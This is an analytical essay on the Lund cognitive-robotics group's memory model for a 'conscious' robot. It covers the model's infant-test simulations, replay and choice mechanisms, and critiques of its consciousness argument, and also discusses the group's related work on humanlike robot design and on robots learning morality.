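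The simulation shows that a weak working memory is enough to produce the error, but not that it is the cause in infants. The psychologist Adele Diamond has proposed that infants instead repeat a movement that earlier brought them the toy. Balkenius and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they could not test it because their model recalls a place without reaching for anything. They also compared only two settings of the gain and did not vary the wait between hiding and search. Infants make the error more often after a longer wait, whereas the model's nodes weaken when new stimuli arrive, not simply as time passes.

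### Daydreams and imagined routes

When it has no task and little input, the memory moves from one stored pattern to another, which the team likens to daydreaming. In one simulation, pattern X shared some features with Y, and Y shared others with Z, but X and Z had none in common. With a little noise (random disturbance of the network's activity), the memory moved between X and Y and between Y and Z, but never directly between X and Z. With more noise, it moved between all three.

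To simulate the recall of episodes, the team trained the system on the sequences X, Y, Z and P, Q, R. It replayed the first sequence when given X and the second when given P. With more noise, it sometimes jumped from Z to Q and produced X, Y, Z, Q, R, a sequence it had never experienced. The team suggests that such combinations could be starting points for new plans, which the robot could later test.

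This is a modest kind of imagination, because the model only puts old states in a new order. It does not combine parts of memories into a new image, as people do when they imagine a sphinx, the team's own example of a fantasy, from memories of lions and humans. The team defines remembering as an image judged to match an actual event, but the model has no component that can tell the replay of a real episode from an invented one. Prescott and Dominey (2024), in *Synthesizing the temporal self*, stress that people experience episodic memories as belonging to a self that persists in time, and review attempts to give robots an autobiographical memory. The Lund model stores sequences of objects and places, but does not represent whose memories they are.

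Replay has a clearer use in the maze simulation. Rats at a junction often look back and forth before they choose a path, and the neuroscientist David Redish has proposed that they are simulating the outcomes. In the model's maze, the left-hand path led through A and B to a dead end at C, and the right-hand path led through X, Y and Z to the goal, G. Once the system had experienced both routes, seeing A from the junction triggered the replay A, B, C, and seeing X triggered X, Y, Z, G. A robot could therefore discover, without moving, that only the right-hand path led to the goal. However, choosing between the paths would require a mechanism still to be built.

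### Simulations and robots

Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the model, including its lack of action selection. It also stores every state in working memory as it occurs and cannot select which ones are worth keeping. All the results come from computer simulations, and the team set the noise, gain and other general parameters by hand to produce the desired behaviour in each task. They expected a complete robot to learn these settings.

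The hand-set values are a serious weakness by the group's later rule of using the same parameters for every experiment. *System-level brain modeling* allows a parameter change only for an independent reason. The A-not-B test meets this condition because the change in gain represents the growth of the prefrontal cortex. For the other tasks, the simulations show that the memory can produce each kind of behaviour, but not that one fixed system can produce them all.

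The team considered testing the system on a humanoid robot an important next step. A robot already had a minimal version of the components, but it could not process sensory input well enough to repeat the experiments in a natural environment. The team planned to pass camera images through a deep-learning network before they reached the "what" system, and to give the "where" system three-dimensional positions.

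The group's later robot work has mostly been on other topics. Conference papers listed by LUCS, Lund University's cognitive science unit, include a 2021 paper on basic visual reflexes for a humanoid robot and a 2022 paper on using speech to reduce the loss of trust in robots. The Ikaros project reported that Ingvarsdóttir and colleagues presented a brain model of touch that used Epi in 2023. The model is based on the premise that touch depends on active exploration. The unit's articles from 2025 and 2026 include studies of how people take turns with a robot that moves late or fails. None of these titles mentions a trial of the complete 2018 memory on Epi, so the robot has apparently not yet taken the A-not-B test.

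### Arousal and awareness

Noise largely determined whether the simulated memory stayed on one thought, followed a remembered episode or wandered. The team attributes control of this in the brain to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that supplies most of the brain with noradrenaline. They follow a proposal that it changes how strongly other cells respond to their input, known as their gain, rather than changing the noise itself. The same noise can then have a small effect at one moment and a large one at another. This gain is separate from the gain of working memory in the A-not-B test.

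When its sensitivity to noise is lowest, the memory system stays stuck in its current state. As the sensitivity increases, it begins to move to similar memories and replay episodes, and eventually it jumps between unrelated memories. The team compares the locus coeruleus to reins that keep thought from galloping away.

In *Arousal and awareness in a humanoid robot*, Balkenius, Tjøstheim and Johansson (2018) describe how a robot could have an arousal system of this kind. Novel stimuli, emotionally charged stimuli and a circadian clock all affect the robot's arousal. The group's comparator could supply the novelty signal, and its amygdala model, which learns which stimuli are good or bad, could supply the emotional one. Arousal determines how aware the robot is, and the researchers match different levels of awareness to different states of consciousness. A state of consciousness in this sense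 is largely how alert a system is, which leaves open whether the robot would experience anything.

Arousal also changes during a task. It controls how random the robot's decisions are, and so whether the robot exploits what it already knows or explores alternatives that might be better. But the memory simulations did not include a working arousal system to make this choice. The team chose each noise level themselves and described the best way to control randomness as an open question.

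### From recalled episodes to a choice

Two years later, the group added a way for the system to make choices. A standard reinforcement learner, like the one in Balkenius's 1994 creature, already has a value for each action. Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning* that people and animals often collect evidence over time instead, partly by imagining what would follow from a choice. The decision researcher Annika Wallin joined the 2018 team for this paper.

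Their example is a shopper comparing two packages of pasta. Shell-shaped pasta may remind the shopper of seashells, then of a warm beach, and the pleasant association counts in favour of that package. In the model, attention settles on one object at a time and picks out one of its attributes, such as shape. The attribute sets off a series of memory states, some linked by similarity and others by remembered episodes. Each state $m$ has a value

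$$V = \sum_i v_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the activity of element $i$ of the memory and $v_i$ is how good or bad that element is.

The model adds each value to a running total, or accumulator, for the object that has its attention. When attention shifts, new values go to the other object's accumulator. The accumulators also inhibit each other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. More noise makes the choice faster but less accurate.

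In one simulation, the model chose between a reward of 0.9 that it could evaluate at once and a reward of 1 that it reached only through a series of remembered steps. With no steps in between, it usually chose the larger reward. With two steps, it chose each about equally often, and with more steps it increasingly chose the smaller one.

People and animals also tend to value a reward less the later it comes, and most reinforcement learning models reproduce this by multiplying future rewards by a fixed discount factor. This model has no such factor, but it still discounts later rewards because a long series of memories reaches its reward less often and so adds to the accumulator less often. A shift of attention is also more likely to interrupt a long series. This explanation is simple, but it makes the discount depend on the number of remembered steps rather than on time. The model would hardly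 discount a holiday a year away if it were only one association from the present, as it might be.

The 2020 model still does not select movements. The group assumed that the robot would interact with whatever object won, and set all the associations in advance instead of having the model learn them. But the model does predict that people choosing between two equally valuable options will prefer the one that calls up fewer intermediate memories. The group says modellers seldom get to test predictions of this kind, and it knew of no experiment that had tested this one.

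## What Balkenius argues about conscious robots

The word "conscious" in the title of the 2018 paper was meant seriously. Balkenius and colleagues make their argument partly in the introduction and partly in the discussion. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Consciousness contains sensations, perceptions and imaginations.
2. Perceptions and imaginations form an inner world, and nothing can be conscious without one.
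3. The minimal criteria for an inner world are object permanence and passing the A-not-B test.
4. The memory system meets both criteria in simulation.
5. A robot with this memory, better sensory processing and a way of selecting actions would therefore have what it needs for a basic form of consciousness.

The team qualifies the last step, saying it holds "at least to the extent that it can be tested in behavioral experiments". They also claim that consciousness arises naturally in such a system, without anyone adding it, once a memory can fill in what the senses leave out and move from one state to another over time.

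The second step says that consciousness requires an inner world, but the conclusion depends on an inner world being sufficient for consciousness. The team's claim that consciousness arises naturally would justify that conclusion, but they give little argument for it. Perhaps the best argument is that consciousness is nothing more than its contents, so a robot with everything on the list would be conscious. However, the list is incomplete by the team's own account. They suggest that the emotional tone of a mind may be the most fundamental component of consciousness, but they leave emotions out of the article.

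The two infant tests are also weak evidence when the subject is a machine. A courier company's tracking system stores the latest known location of every parcel. It represents parcels that nobody can see, and if a parcel has passed through depot A ten times and then moved to depot B, the system gives B as the location. It would pass both tests in much the same sense as the simulated memory did, and nobody thinks it is conscious. An infant's success is stronger evidence, because we have other reasons to think that infants have minds and because nobody designed them to pass.

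The team could reply that how the system works matters more than its score. Their network also completes shapes, replays episodes and wanders between memories, and a tracking system does none of this. This argument is better, but it depends on the system's internal workings, which behavioural experiments show only indirectly.

Taken strictly, the tests also exclude too much. Nine-month-old infants typically fail the A-not-B test. If passing it is a minimum for an inner world, and an inner world is necessary for consciousness, then these infants are not conscious, which few people would accept. The team describes the infants' error as a sign of limited object permanence, so it may see an inner world as a matter of degree. It would then need to explain how much of an inner world consciousness requires.

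### Sensations and qualia

In *Robot Memory*, on his philosophy blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins approved of the design's general direction and of imitating human memory instead of giving the robot a computer's perfect recall. His main objection is to the first step. The team writes that sensations such as tastes, colours and itches are what philosophers call qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Hankins replies that sensations, as usually understood, are physical events that other people can investigate, unlike qualia.

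His example is the "zombie twin", from a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher David Chalmers. The twin is physically identical to a person but has no experience. Its eyes and brain respond to a ripe tomato exactly as the person's do, so it has the sensation of red in Hankins's sense, but it does not experience seeing red. If such a being is possible, a robot could have all the contents on the team's list, understood as physical processes, and still lack phenomenal consciousness. Hankins concludes that the paper does not help with the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience.

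Functionalists would deny that the twin is possible. They define a mental state by what it does, so a state that does everything seeing red does in a person is seeing red, with no experience missing. Hankins allows for a sceptical reply of this kind, that there may be nothing "hard" to explain. Even if there is, he thinks an account of the objective side of thought would be a major achievement. The team's claim that consciousness need not be added makes most sense on a functionalist view, though they don't use the word.

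But functionalism sets a high standard. Seeing red makes a berry stand out from the leaves, calls up memories, affects mood, and lets a person compare the colour with orange and talk about it. In the simulations, the features of an object are active units that help the network recall a place or another object. A functionalist could accept the team's general view of consciousness and still doubt that this system does enough to be conscious.

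### The robot that drove blindfolded

In *The inner world of a simple robot*, two other Lund researchers, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007), argued that there was a prima facie case for saying that a much simpler robot had an inner world in the same sense as humans. They thought engineers could improve the robot, without any new principle, until this description seemed intuitively reasonable. They have also attributed subjective experience to such a robot, which goes further than the 2018 team's qualified conclusion.

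Their argument is based on a theory by the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow. Normally a stimulus causes activity in the sensory parts of the brain, this activity prepares a movement, and the movement changes what the animal senses next. Hesslow proposes that the brain can also hold back the movement and let its preparation trigger the sensory activity that the movement would have produced. That activity then prepares another movement, so the animal can go through a series of actions and their consequences without moving.

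The robot was a simulated Khepera, a wheeled machine about 55 millimetres across. Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001) first trained it to follow corridors and predict its next sensor readings. They published the work as *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, in proceedings that Balkenius co-edited. When they replaced the real readings with the robot's predictions, it missed turns or turned the wrong way. Its front sensors had such a short range that they were rarely active, and it had learned to predict that nothing would change.

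Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, gave the robot a longer-range sensor and a simpler course of four corridors, with a rod at the end of each. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects and mutates the best networks, first trained a module to drive with real input. At each step the module's score was

$$f = v_l + v_r - |v_l - v_r|$$

where $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, scaled so that 0 is full speed backwards and 1 is full speed forwards. This equals twice the speed of the slower wheel, so it rewards fast, straight driving. The researchers then trained a second module to supply predicted input, and scored it by how well the robot drove blindfolded, with no reward for accurate predictions.

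In some runs, the robot drove blindfolded for hundreds of steps and made its turns on time, though many other runs ended in collisions. But the input it generated for itself looked nothing like real sensor readings, and worked partly as a counter of the steps between turns. The researchers asked whether this was a simulation of perception at all. They suggested that it might be better to compare activity deeper in the network, which was somewhat more similar with and without the blindfold.

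A step counter is poor evidence of an inner world in the human sense, but the robot had captured something about its surroundings. In one run, after the researchers had removed the walls, it made its first turn too early and would have hit a wall if the walls had still been there. It still traced the shape of the course quite accurately.

In *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, Hesslow (2012) addressed the objection that the robot merely contains a causal chain, like countless other things with internal events. He asked his audience to suppose that the robot could respond to the same simulated obstacle in many ways, such as describing or drawing it. The actual robot, a Khepera, could only set the speeds of its two wheels. By contrast, the 2018 memory recalls recognisable objects and places but cannot act on what it recalls.

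### Whether behaviour can settle the question

The qualification about behavioural experiments has become harder to rely on as AI systems have become more humanlike. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert argued in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* (2025) that humanlike behaviour is not enough to show humanlike consciousness. The "pretty hard problem" is to find general criteria for deciding which things, such as robots, bats or termite colonies, have experiences.

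Schubert imagines Bob, a deaf man whose glasses display a written account of every sound around him. Bob converses normally, remarks on a noisy motorbike and recognises a favourite song on the radio. He behaves like someone who hears, but he has no experience of sound. Schubert suggests that Bob lacks a link in working memory between the description of a sound and the stream of sensory signals it came from. An engineer could therefore build a capable robot with or without experiences by including or omitting this link.

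The example of Bob is less of a problem for behavioural tests than it seems. An experimenter could play him an unfamiliar tune and ask him to hum it, and he would fail unless the glasses described every note. He also has visual experiences, because he sees the text. The example shows that a person can replace one sense with another, but not that a being with no experience could behave as people do.

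If Schubert's proposal is right, we should look for consciousness inside the machine. The Lund design does fairly well by that standard, because its working memory can reactivate the colours and shapes of a remembered object. In the simulations, though, the team supplied these as simple patterns. To be linked to a continuous stream of sensory signals, the design would need the cameras the team planned to add.

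Researchers are far from agreeing on any such criterion. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that we don't know whether AI systems can be conscious, and that people will build thousands or millions of disputed cases before anyone knows. Gärdenfors, one of the four researchers behind the 2018 argument, thinks that computers cannot think and have no consciousness, according to Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*. This seems inconsistent with a conscious robot whose memory would run on a computer, unless he means only current systems. He was speaking for himself, so we can't infer from his remarks what Balkenius thinks of language models.

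### Robots that look like robots

People readily treat machines as if they had minds, whether or not the machines are conscious. In *Almost Alive*, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) argue that designers should use this tendency to make robots easier to understand, without pretending that the robots are human.

They trace the pretence back to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. In 1966 the program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules and ready-made replies, and some users asked to be left alone with it to discuss their problems. Later, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built androids with silicone skin, including a copy of himself. The illusion breaks easily. At an exhibition in Osaka, one of the two Lund researchers mistook an android for a person giving a talk until noticing its odd posture. People also quickly notice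 when a robot repeats a phrase or movement exactly.

Balkenius and Johansson would have robots copy human movement and gaze instead. When two people meet in a corridor, each can usually see whether the other has noticed them and which way they will go. A robot that moves at a human speed and looks where it is about to act gives people the same information, which is useful even if the robot has no social role. Epi follows this principle by combining a plainly mechanical body with humanlike signals.

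They cite the block-stacking experiment with Ingar Brinck and others as evidence that small changes in movement greatly affect how people react, but the experiment's results don't support so strong a conclusion.

Epi's pupils are a harder case for honest design because the two researchers want them to influence people unconsciously. They would presumably argue that the pupils show what is happening in the robot's control system, including its model of emotion. In that sense the signal is accurate. But people may take the widening pupils as a sign of feeling, and the robot's mechanical body does little to correct this because they are unaware of the effect.

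Balkenius and Johansson also discuss the film *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer has to decide whether a robot is conscious. According to them, Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that it does not matter, because it is reasonable to treat a robot that appears conscious as conscious, just as we do with other people without proof. Balkenius and Johansson report this view with some sympathy but do not plainly adopt it. It would be consistent with the behavioural qualification of 2018. The philosopher Kathinka Evers takes the opposite view in Uppsala University's *Artificial consciousness* (2026) and attributes the impression that an AI is conscious to a bias in the observer.

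### Teaching a robot right and wrong

Balkenius has also worked on how robots could behave morally. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues wrote that the public may be exaggerating the threat from AI, but that robots in homes, hospitals and armies still need safety measures. They reject fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. To follow such a rule, a robot would have to understand it fully, perceive the situation accurately and reason perfectly about the consequences.

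They propose that a robot should learn morality from experience, much as a child does. It would start with values that come from its own body, such as a need for energy, and develop through contact with people. It would also need social emotions, the ability to learn by watching others, and an understanding of causes, consequences and other people's goals.

In the main example, the robot sees one person hit another. It detects the victim's cry or pained expression and lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as if it had hit the victim itself. It also works out who caused the harm, learns to expect more harm from that person, and may step in.

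The emotions in the model have a simple arithmetic. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad, frustration follows when the good thing fails to happen, and relief when the bad thing does. The overall value of an emotional state is

$$V = \text{hope} - \text{fear} + \text{relief} - \text{frustration}$$

Pride is the social version of hope, an expectation of praise, and shame is an expectation of blame. After an event, the new value is the value of the outcome minus the value the robot expected. If the robot expected praise worth 0.8 and received 0.3, the new value is −0.5. This rule fits disappointment well, but it fits poorly with another of the researchers' examples, in which more praise than expected turns into embarrassment. They class embarrassment as a negative emotion, but the rule gives a positive value.

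A robot that learns from reactions could miss a harm that the victim hides or does not yet know about, and it could learn bad habits from bad company. The researchers themselves cite Albert Bandura's experiment in which children who watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it too. They conclude that their seven abilities lay the foundation for robots that can feel guilt, shame and pride. But they define shame by what it does, so their use of "feel" raises the same question as the use of "conscious" in the 2018 argument.

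A moral robot also has to decide in time. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) compared three algorithms in a simulated environment to measure how much computing time is needed for duty-based ethics and for consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. They found that the time depends closely on both the ethical theory and the design of the algorithm. Judging actions by their results can be slow because a robot with ten possible actions at each step has 1,000 sequences to consider if it looks three steps ahead, and a million if it looks six. A ban on a type of action can be much quicker to check, if the robot can recognise the action.

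### Progress and risk

Balkenius described similar work in his interview with Lund University, from late 2019 or early 2020. He was testing ethical theories on robots to see how they worked in practice, and warned that a robot might interpret a rule in a way its designers had not intended. He considered robots a bad idea as company for old people, but expected them to be useful for helping people continue to live at home. He thought that AI had come too far for anyone to slow it down, and that people should therefore try to get the best results from it.

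Balkenius also objected to exaggeration in robotics on ethical grounds, saying, "The aim of the research is not fulfilled if we are not honest." By this standard, the 2018 paper's open account of its limits is better than its title, which describes the work as a memory system for a conscious robot.

In the same interview, he predicted that robots would not overtake people in his lifetime. He thought the field was only beginning. Robots could work in factories, warehouses and large offices without carpets or thresholds, he said, but a home required much more intelligence. He was happy with his robot lawnmower but less so with his robot vacuum cleaner.

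Since then, AI has advanced much faster than this forecast suggested. By late 2026 the best systems could hold open-ended conversations, carry out long tasks on their own and outperform most experts in much of mathematics and programming. These are software abilities, and tidying a cluttered room is a different problem, but Balkenius's forecast was about intelligence, and it looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2020.
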